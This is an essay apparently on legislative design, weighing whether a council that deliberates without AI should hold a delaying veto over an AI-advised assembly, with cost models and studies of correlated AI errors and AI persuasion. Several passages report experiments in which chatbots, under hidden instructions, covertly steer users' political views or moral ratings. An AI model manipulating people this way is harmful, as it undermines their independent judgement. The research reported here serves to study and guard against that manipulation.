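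This is one reason to have non-experts review experts. American courts review the rules that government agencies make, although judges usually know much less about the subject than the agency does. Vermeule quotes a law review article by John Applegate that defends such review as "a hedge against the tunnel vision" of experts. On this view, judges add a broader perspective to the agency's greater technical knowledge.

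Vermeule reports an example from the political scientist Krishna Ladha. Three people each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. Two newcomers join them who are right only 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, yet the majority of the five is now always right.

Adding two less accurate members to a group of three can improve its majority decisions if the newcomers are right exactly when most of the original members are wrong. Suppose the group makes ten decisions. On seven, all three original members are right and both newcomers are wrong, so the right answer wins by three votes to two. On each of the other three, a different pair of original members is wrong, but the third member and both newcomers are right, so the right answer again wins by three votes to two. Without the newcomers, the group would have got those three decisions wrong.

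Ladha's result requires the newcomers to make their mistakes where the others are right, so independence is not enough. If all five people made their mistakes independently, adding the newcomers would cut the majority's accuracy from about 90 per cent to 72. Vermeule calls the favourable case a theoretical possibility and accepts that a group can lose more from its new members' ignorance than it gains from their different outlook.

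A suspensive veto avoids part of this danger because the council's votes don't count towards the assembly's decision. The council only decides which questions the assembly must vote on again. A council with poor judgement can still help if the assembly can recognise a good objection.

The interval before the second vote may help too. In experiments that Vermeule cites, people who estimated a quantity twice did better if they waited before the second estimate, because their first answer then influenced them less. Averaging estimates from two different people worked better still. Vermeule uses these findings to propose that the US Supreme Court should create a binding precedent only by deciding the same point the same way in two different annual terms. The wait would give the judges time to rethink and critics time to respond.

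### Blocking, delaying and advising compared

The model compares three powers for a council that reviews decisions an assembly has approved. It uses the less accurate council from the example above, which objects to half of the bad decisions and 30 per cent of the good ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of approved decisions that are bad | 0.1 |
| t | Chance that the council objects to a bad decision | 0.5 |
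| f | Chance that the council objects to a good decision (a false alarm) | 0.3 |
| L | Loss from a bad decision | 10 |
| G | Gain from a good decision | 4 |
| c | Cost of delaying a good decision | 0.2 |
| r | Chance that reconsideration drops a bad decision | 0.5 |
| w | Chance that reconsideration drops a good decision | 0.05 |

The values are illustrative, because voting records don't reveal the real ones.

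With an absolute veto, every objection kills the decision. The society avoids the loss from the bad decisions the council catches and gives up the gain from the good ones it blocks. Per decision, the veto is worth

btL − (1 − b)fG.

With a suspensive veto, the assembly reconsiders. It drops a share r of the bad decisions that the council objected to, and it confirms most of the good ones, which then cost only the delay. It drops a share w of the good ones by mistake, and their whole gain is lost. The veto is worth

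btrL − (1 − b)f[(1 − w)c + wG].

The same formula applies to advice, with c at zero because advice delays nothing. The assembly can also ignore advice more easily, so the example sets r at 0.1 and w at 0.01.

| Power | Bad decisions stopped, per 100 | Good decisions lost | Good decisions delayed | Value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | 5 | 27 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Suspensive veto | 2.5 | 1.35 | 25.65 | +0.14 |
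| Advice | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.04 |

A value of zero means the council makes no difference. The absolute veto is much worse than having no council. It would be slightly worse even if the council caught every bad decision, because it also blocks 27 good ones. The suspensive veto stops only half as many bad decisions but loses hardly any good ones.

The council in this example is a poor judge. When it disagrees with the assembly, the assembly is right 27 times out of 32. An objection raises the chance that a decision is bad only from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. That increase is far too small to justify blocking the decision, but it does justify a second look, which does little harm. With these values, an absolute veto is worthwhile only if the council catches at least two bad decisions for every five good ones it blocks, whereas a suspensive veto is worthwhile even if the council catches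 only one for every 12 good ones it delays.

The gain is modest, however. Without a council, the assembly's decisions are worth 2.6 each on average, so the suspensive veto improves them by between 5 and 6 per cent.

The model leaves out any benefit from postponing a bad decision that the assembly later confirms. A harmful law that starts a year late may do a year's less harm, so including this benefit would favour the suspensive veto. In the model, the council objects only to decisions it thinks are bad, whereas the French Senate can use delay to bargain for other things.

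### Where the ranking changes

Each row of the next table changes one value and keeps the rest as they were.

| Value changed | Suspensive veto stops being the best when | Best power then |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (f) | Below about 0.08 | Absolute veto |
| Loss from a bad decision (L) | Above about 39 | Absolute veto |
| Share of decisions that are bad (b) | Above about 0.30 | Absolute veto |
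| Share of decisions that are bad (b) | Below about 0.05 | Advice |
| Bad decisions dropped (r) | Below about 0.29 | Advice |
| Good decisions dropped (w) | Above about 0.15 | Advice |
| Cost of delay (c) | Above about 0.61 | Advice |

Blocking is best when the council seldom raises a false alarm or when a bad decision would be catastrophic. A worse-informed council will probably raise too many false alarms to meet the first condition, but it could still meet the second, the condition on L, if one bad decision did about ten times as much harm as a good decision does good. This supports giving even a mediocre council an absolute veto over a few extreme decisions, but only if those who define "extreme" can keep the category small.

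Advice is best when the assembly rarely errs. If only one decision in 100 were bad, the suspensive veto would be worth −0.09, because the council would delay good decisions and find almost nothing to correct. But if that one bad decision did 100 units of harm instead of ten, the veto would be worth +0.13. When the assembly is very accurate, the council should therefore review only decisions where a mistake would do great harm, such as permanent ones.

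The values of r and w matter most, because they show whether the assembly can tell a good objection from a bad one. If the assembly dropped good and bad decisions at the same rate, the suspensive veto would do more harm than good in this example, whatever that rate was. A reversal, such as the British MPs' on assisted dying, is therefore weak evidence by itself that delay improves decisions.

An r of 0.5 may be too generous for a council that is wrong in 27 of its 32 objections. Members of the assembly could learn that its objections were usually mistaken and stop reading them carefully. If r fell below about 0.21, no council would be better than one with a suspensive veto. The council can protect r by objecting less often, even if it then misses some bad decisions. If it objected to only 40 per cent of the bad decisions and 10 per cent of the good ones, four of every 13 objections would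 be right instead of five of every 32, and with r still at 0.5, the suspensive veto would be worth 0.16 instead of 0.14.

The society in the model may not need a council. If the assembly had to vote twice on everything, with the same r and w, the rule would be worth 0.15 per decision, slightly more than the council's veto. The second vote would catch half the bad decisions instead of a quarter, which would outweigh the harm from briefly delaying all the good ones. Some legislatures already have such rules, but Vermeule notes that a chamber that made its own rule can waive it when passions run high.

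The case for the council is that it gives members a reason to think again. An automatic second vote, with no objection to answer, can easily become a formality, as Japan's same-day overrides did even after an upper house had objected. In the example, the automatic rule loses its advantage as soon as r falls below 0.5, and at 0.4 it is worth only 0.05. So a council that knows less than the assembly could be worth having for the quality of its reasons, even if it were no better than chance at identifying bad decisions.

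### What waiting can teach

The council may also help by objecting when more information is on its way. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until then option value. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, Arrow and Fisher were the first to show, in 1974, that waiting for information has value when a decision is irreversible.

Suppose a law has a 60 per cent chance of working and a 40 per cent chance of failing. If it works, it brings a total benefit of 10, of which 1 comes in the first year. If it fails, it does a total harm of 12, of which 1 also comes in the first year. Passing it now, with no possibility of repeal, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2. This is positive, so a simple comparison of expected benefit and harm favours the law.

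Now suppose that a year's wait would reveal whether the law will work. The assembly would pass it only if the news was good and would lose the first year's benefit, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. The delay is worthwhile because the law is permanent. If the assembly could instead pass the law now and repeal it after a year, doing so would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1, or 5.6, more than waiting is worth. If the year brought no news and the assembly passed the permanent law anyway, waiting would be worth 1.0, slightly less than passing it at once.

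*The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) applies this reasoning to legislation by treating a new law as an investment that lawmakers cannot fully recover if it turns out badly. According to Fagan and Khan's summary in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model favours delay when four conditions are met: the expense of making the law is unrecoverable, the circumstances are becoming clearer, the law will be worth more later, and its early benefits are small. A permanent ban on raising animals for food would meet the first condition, but it would fail the last if the animals suffer as much as its supporters believe, because every year of delay would then do great harm.

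A crisis can also arrive before a delayed law does, and Fagan and Khan build their own model around this risk. They add that people prepare for laws they expect soon. If a government announces that it will soon build a sea wall, residents may stay and repair their houses, which makes the wall more valuable, but they may leave if the wall is many years away. The loss from delay, c, therefore includes preparations that people never make as well as late benefits. In the model above, advice does better than the suspensive veto once c exceeds 0.61, or about 15 per cent of a good decision's value.

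Courts sometimes use delay to make up for their lack of expertise. Allensworth, in *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty*, argues that the US Supreme Court sometimes declines to change a legal rule when new scientific arguments first appear, then changes it later because of the same arguments. The justices are not scientists, but they can wait to see whether a finding holds up. An unassisted council could do the same with a claim it cannot check. Waiting helps only if independent researchers test the claim in the meantime.

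Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, defend timing rules on wider grounds. They argue that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when costs and benefits arrive and so who bears or enjoys them. They think timing rules should reduce both faults in deliberation and agency problems, in which representatives serve themselves instead of the public. For example, a majority that wants to reward its supporters just before an election gains less from a law that cannot take effect until afterwards. A delay might therefore discourage some bad laws even if nobody learned anything during it.

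When a decision is reversible, the assembly can often reconsider it without delaying it first, by passing a temporary law that takes effect at once and lapses on a fixed date unless renewed. Gersen observes elsewhere that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this difference affects how information and expertise enter policymaking. A temporary ban on raising animals for food would produce evidence about jobs, diets and prices that waiting could not. But the ban would be a poor choice if farmers destroyed herds and equipment that nobody could replace when it lapsed.

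### Whether a later check makes the first body careless

People may take less care over a decision if they expect someone else to check it. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former head of a university department describes documents that passed through several reviewers and still had glaring errors, apparently because each reviewer assumed another would read them closely. The essay argues that one person with sole responsibility would have done better, and it applies the same reasoning to legislatures, courts and presidents, though it says such failures happen only some of the time.

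Vermeule (2013), in *The Risks of Deliberation*, likewise accepts that second opinions can encourage the hasty decisions they are supposed to prevent. But some studies of compulsory second opinions in medicine suggested that their main benefit was to make the first doctor more diligent. A doctor who expects a review might also avoid a correct but unusual diagnosis because a colleague would probably reject it.

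Even a small change in how carefully the assembly decides would matter a great deal. In the example, 10 per cent of the assembly's decisions are bad. If the council's existence raised that figure to 11.3 per cent, the extra mistakes would cancel the benefit of the suspensive veto. If it made members more careful and lowered the figure to 9 per cent, the benefit would rise from 0.14 to 0.26. The council's effect on decisions it never objects to could therefore outweigh the benefit of its objections.

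An assembly has less excuse for carelessness under a suspensive veto than under an absolute one, because it must make the final decision itself. Its members cannot assume that the council will stop a bad law, and they have little reason to rely on a council that they believe knows less than they do. In Britain, many MPs voted for the assisted dying bill in 2025 assuming that the Lords, who could amend it, would examine it further. Members have less reason to rely on a council that can object but cannot rewrite the text.

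A mild check may also do less to encourage care. Niblett (2017), in *Delaying declarations of constitutional invalidity*, studies courts that find a law unconstitutional but postpone when it loses force. He sees good reasons for delay in some cases, but argues that it leads governments to do less to keep their laws constitutional. In 1789, Mounier similarly predicted that deputies would take more care over laws the king could refuse outright.

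A short delay does the public little harm when an objection is mistaken, but it also gives the assembly little reason to heed a sound one. Publishing the council's reasons before the second vote would give members another reason to heed it, since voters could later see who had read a sound objection and ignored it.

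## Giving a delaying veto to a body that deliberates without AI

The argument for giving an unassisted council a delaying veto over an AI-assisted assembly has four premises. People who deliberate with AI advisers may share errors that come from those advisers. A council that deliberates without AI will notice some of these errors. A delay gives the assembly time to check the council's objections. Because the assembly is usually better informed, it should make the final decision. Researchers tested parts of this argument in 2025 and 2026, but on individuals and small groups, not on legislatures.

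### Whether advisers pass on shared errors

AI systems from different companies often make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three of them to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had since been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Among human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The three systems are now out of date, but better ones may share even more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlations among more accurate systems and among those from the same developer.

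Shared errors matter only if people adopt them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots slipped in arguments against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. These users' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. In another group, one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

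The hidden campaign achieved little, largely because the subject seldom came up in conversation. For forty per cent of the people in that group, it never came up at all. Members of an assembly lack this protection because they ask their advisers about the bill they are voting on.

An earlier test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to the members' situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations. If votes moved in the same proportion to views as they did on basic income, they would shift by about ten percentage points. Among the 190 members who voted on the permanent ban on raising animals for food, that would be 19 votes, enough to turn the result from 110 to 80 into 91 to 99. Legislators have parties and firmer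 opinions, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

It is less clear that shared advisers make people's views more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, then let some of them talk to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought people who leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Accuracy on tasks with a right answer also rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of this convergence was probably towards the truth.

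Political opinions did not converge in the same way. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI systems, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. Opinions on the proposals varied slightly more after the policy conversations, though not clearly more than among people who had talked about travel. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests and concluded that shared AI tools made contestants' code look more alike but did not make them solve the problem in more similar ways.

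Yet Hewitt and colleagues found that all six systems moved average opinion in much the same way. Average opinion can shift without the spread narrowing, so members could disagree as much as before even after their advisers had moved them all in one direction. Lively debate in the assembly would therefore be poor evidence that its members did not share an error.

### What a council without AI would notice

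People who work alone do better than people with an AI adviser when the adviser is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot they had programmed to give either right answers or confident wrong ones. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), those who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above people working alone when it was right, and 15 points below them when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice still lowered accuracy when people had incentives to do well.

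These figures support both listening to the council and leaving the final decision to the assembly. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, people who consult it score 21 points higher on average than people working alone (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15). They score higher on average as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. People working alone do better on the one question in ten that the chatbot gets wrong, but a council would not know which question that was. It would often disagree on the other nine too, so most of its disagreements would be mistaken, as they were in the earlier model.

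Decisions about values can't be marked right or wrong, but comparing them with decisions made by groups without AI can still show that an AI system has changed the outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 675 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real money between charities, with and without an AI facilitator. One version of the facilitator lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, possibly because it restated unusual proposals and so gave them more weight. Groups agreed no more closely than before, yet people preferred having the facilitator.

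The researchers could see this shift only by averaging over many groups, and they had not planned to test for it. A single council that differed from the assembly by five points would prove nothing, because any two groups may differ by that much. One remedy is to divide the council into panels that deliberate separately, as Sieyès wanted for the French Assembly. If five panels all raise the same objection, chance is a less convincing explanation.

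The council may also make the same mistakes as the AI advisers, because AI systems learn from what people have written. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, human forecasters tended to make mistakes on the same subjects as the AI systems he tested later. He compared only five subject areas, so the pattern could be a coincidence. But if the advisers have learned a common human prejudice about animals, a council of ordinary people will probably have it too.

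Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with four earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, questioned experts and debated in small groups. Conversations with AI tended to move opinion in the same direction as these debates had. This is reassuring about the AI advisers, but it suggests that a council would often reach the same view as the assembly and have nothing to object to. However, only the debates narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A council whose members have to persuade each other might therefore find compromises that an assembly of separately advised members would miss.

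### How quickly an adviser's influence fades

A delay could help even if nobody checked anything, because some people drift back to their earlier views after being persuaded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, about 60 per cent of the effect remained after three weeks.

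Moral judgements may be slower to recover. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample was small.

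An assembly would not benefit much from this fading, because its members would keep talking to their advisers throughout the delay. The figures matter more for choosing council members, since someone who gave up AI on the day they joined could carry its influence into their first cases. Several months without it beforehand would be safer, though members would still meet people, books and news reports that AI had shaped.

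### The same members with the same advisers

Suppose the advisers have overestimated how quickly crops could replace meat and milk. The council objects, and the members ask the same advisers whether the objection has merit. Six months later the members vote for the ban again, making the same mistake but with better arguments for it. The delay has harmed whoever was waiting for the law and may have made the error harder to correct.

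The experiments make this a serious worry. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested mostly gave people arguments for whatever they leaned towards, and members who have already voted for the ban lean towards it. Talking to the chatbot also made people more confident in their decisions, including decisions with no right answer. In simulations in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), groups that repeatedly consulted one AI authority became more confident and clustered around an extreme view. The simulated people were much simpler than real ones, so this shows only that such an outcome is possible.

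To put the objection into the earlier model, suppose a second vote corrects half of all ordinary mistakes but only one in 20 of those that came from the advisers. The suspensive veto then does more harm than good if the advisers cause more than about 64 per cent of the mistakes the council catches. That share is quite conceivable in a society that relies heavily on AI.

Switching to different AI advisers is the easiest reply and probably the weakest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which the AI systems that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 systems was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single system at 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote rejected a correct answer that at least one system had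 given. Members would therefore learn more from seeing where their advisers disagree than from knowing what most of them think.

An AI adviser's instructions may matter more than who made it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 83 people in which 59 per cent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent after talking to a balanced one. The assembly could instruct an adviser to argue the council's case as well as it can. This would make members more likely to change their minds, but not necessarily for the better, because a chatbot that can argue any side will also make a bad objection sound good.

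The French rule of 1791 required new legislatures because their members would have no earlier vote to defend. That does not help if the new members consult the same AI advisers as their predecessors. They could read the council's objection and cast a trial vote before asking any AI system about it. If most of them sided with the council at first but changed their minds after consulting the advisers, everyone would know that the advice had caused the change, though not whether it was right.

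A referendum would bring in people who depend on AI advisers less than the members do, because politics seldom comes up when people use AI for everyday tasks. But it would also give millions of voters a reason to ask their AI advisers about the issue. Unless the advisers stayed neutral, these would be the kind of direct conversations that moved opinions most in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. A referendum also takes months, and it reduces the council's objection to a yes-or-no question.

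The most promising reply is to require the assembly to answer in terms that a person without AI can check. If the advisers estimate that crops could replace meat and milk within two years, the assembly would have to publish the surveys and arithmetic behind the figure. Council members could then redo the arithmetic and question the people who did the surveys. Someone other than the advisers would be testing the claim, which none of the other replies guarantees.

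One drawback is that some true conclusions will rest on evidence too extensive or too technical for anyone to follow unaided, and the assembly would have to defend them with simpler and weaker arguments. The assembly could still override the council, so the veto would delay these conclusions but not block them. The council also needs its own witnesses and sources, because it cannot find a misleading omission by checking only what the reply contains.

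### The cost of waiting while AI moves quickly

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to waiting a fixed 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment. Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls it an experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen.

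Unlike a suspensive veto, the 14-day wait begins without an objection and ends without a second decision. Beyond the delay itself, its value depends entirely on what people find out in those two weeks. Häggström thinks the wait is absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models separated the present from a loss of control, the waits would add only 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI systems would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they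 illustrate how a wait that applies repeatedly can cause a total delay longer than the wait itself.

A council that delayed every step of a long programme would have the same cumulative effect. Six decisions made one after another, each delayed by six months, would take three extra years. The council could avoid some of this delay by studying each bill while the assembly debated it, if the assembly published the bill when debate began. The House of Lords' delay similarly runs from a bill's second reading in the Commons. Even then, 14 days would hardly be enough for people without AI to find and hear witnesses. With so little time, the council would have to object before it understood the question or let the decision pass.

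Competition makes delay even more harmful. Häggström reports that Amodei will not adopt the longer waits unless rival companies have to do the same. A country whose assembly waits six months may likewise find that other countries have settled the matter in the meantime, and the assembly's members would then have good reason to abolish the council.

Fast progress could also make waiting more useful, because the assembly may have better AI advisers by the second vote, and they might correct the mistake themselves. But more accurate systems seem to share more of their errors, so if a new adviser confirms the old advice, that is weaker evidence than it looks.

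### Emergencies and decisions nobody can undo

Any delay of months needs an exception for emergencies, as the French Assembly found in 1792. A large majority is an unreliable test of a real emergency, because advisers who have wrongly convinced members that a matter is urgent may well have convinced two thirds of them. It is safer to have the assembly's emergency laws lapse after a few months, as Ireland's do. A false alarm by the advisers would then do limited harm, and the council could examine the law while it was in force.

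This fails when the emergency measure is irreversible. A livestock disease might call for the slaughter of every animal in a region within days. The council could not assess that in time, and the animals would already be dead when the law lapsed. The assembly has to be able to act, and the council can only examine whether the assembly should act the same way next time.

The case for a power stronger than delay is best when a decision is irreversible and there is no emergency. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that institutions should have a binding veto over the transfer or deployment of AI research for harmful military uses. The veto would apply only when a predefined trigger was met, such as a breach of international law, and could be appealed. They support the proposal with a small mathematical model, but it assumes perfect enforcement, so it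 cannot show that vetoes work. Narrow triggers are still a good idea for a council that knows less than the assembly, because they limit how many good decisions the council can block.

A clause that stops later assemblies from repealing a law would be a suitable trigger for the veto. If the council wrongly blocks such a clause, the assembly still has its ban on raising animals for food and only has to keep supporting it. If the council is right, later assemblies can correct a mistake that would otherwise have been permanent. A wrong objection would therefore do little harm and a correct one could do a lot of good, and these are the conditions in which an absolute veto does best in the earlier model.

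Physical irreversibility is harder to deal with. If the ban leads farmers to slaughter the last animals of a breed, repealing it later will not bring the breed back, and a suspensive veto can only delay the loss. Extending the absolute veto to all physically irreversible decisions would give the council power over much ordinary policy, such as felling an old forest or flooding a valley. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because nothing could make up for another year of animal suffering. For these decisions, the council could press the assembly to preserve a way to reverse the effects where that costs little, for example by keeping a small breeding herd, but if the assembly refuses, the suspensive veto protects too little.

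### A rule and one proposal

The following rule is for an assembly of 200 and a council of 60 that sits in five separate panels before voting together. The time periods are illustrative.

| Part | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote | At least 31 council members object by name and give joint written reasons | Spain's absolute majority and statement of reasons |
| Deadline | The council has 60 days, and silence lets the law go ahead | Several presidential vetoes |
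| Reply | The assembly answers each reason with evidence that people can check without AI | Inferred from the Belgian replies and the experiments on AI advice |
| Amendment | The assembly may change the parts under objection without starting a new delay | Adapted from Britain's suggested amendments |
| Override | Two thirds of all members after one month, an absolute majority after six, a simple majority after twelve | Extends Spain's two-stage override |
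| Emergencies | Two thirds can put a law into force at once for 90 days | Adapted from Ireland |
| Permanence | A clause against repeal needs the council's consent | Inferred, with the Lords' veto on longer parliaments as a model |

Some of these parts come from published proposals, including Bulmer's two-threshold override, La Rochefoucauld's examining council, Amodei's fixed wait and the narrow triggers of Sahoo and colleagues. None of those proposals combines the parts this way or is meant for a body that deliberates without AI. That use, the separate panels, the checkable reply and the council's control over permanence are inferences from the cases.

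Even a two-thirds majority has to wait a month, in case its members have all made the same mistake. The recorded vote prevents a few members from imposing a delay the way some peers did with the assisted dying bill.

Suppose the assembly passes the permanent ban on 1 March by 110 votes to 80, to take effect two years later. On 30 April, 38 council members object. They oppose making the ban permanent, want to save some breeding animals, and doubt the advisers' estimate that crops can replace meat and milk everywhere within two years.

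The advisers draft a long defence of the estimate within minutes, but the reply must include the evidence. A council member works through the evidence and finds that the survey behind the estimate covered only lowland farms. The council calls two hill farmers, who explain that their land grows little but grass. The assembly then gives hill farms five more years and pays for a small herd of each breed. It also drops the permanence clause because the council will not consent to it.

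At the end of May the ban has 118 supporters, 16 short of two thirds. On 30 October it passes by 112 votes to 79, with 101 needed. A vote of 98 to 85 would have fallen short in October, but the same vote could have passed the ban the following April, when a simple majority is enough.

The delay lasts eight months from the first vote. If the assembly postpones the ban's starting date by the same amount, lowland animals will spend eight more months on farms, and hill animals several more years. Supporters of the ban will count that as a serious harm, and if the council had been wrong about the survey, the delay would have achieved nothing.

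The rule could also fail to catch the mistake. The survey might have covered every kind of farm but relied on one unusually good harvest, and the council might have found nobody who knew this. The ban would then have passed in October with the error uncorrected. Without the permanence clause, a later assembly could at least repeal the ban once the shortages began.
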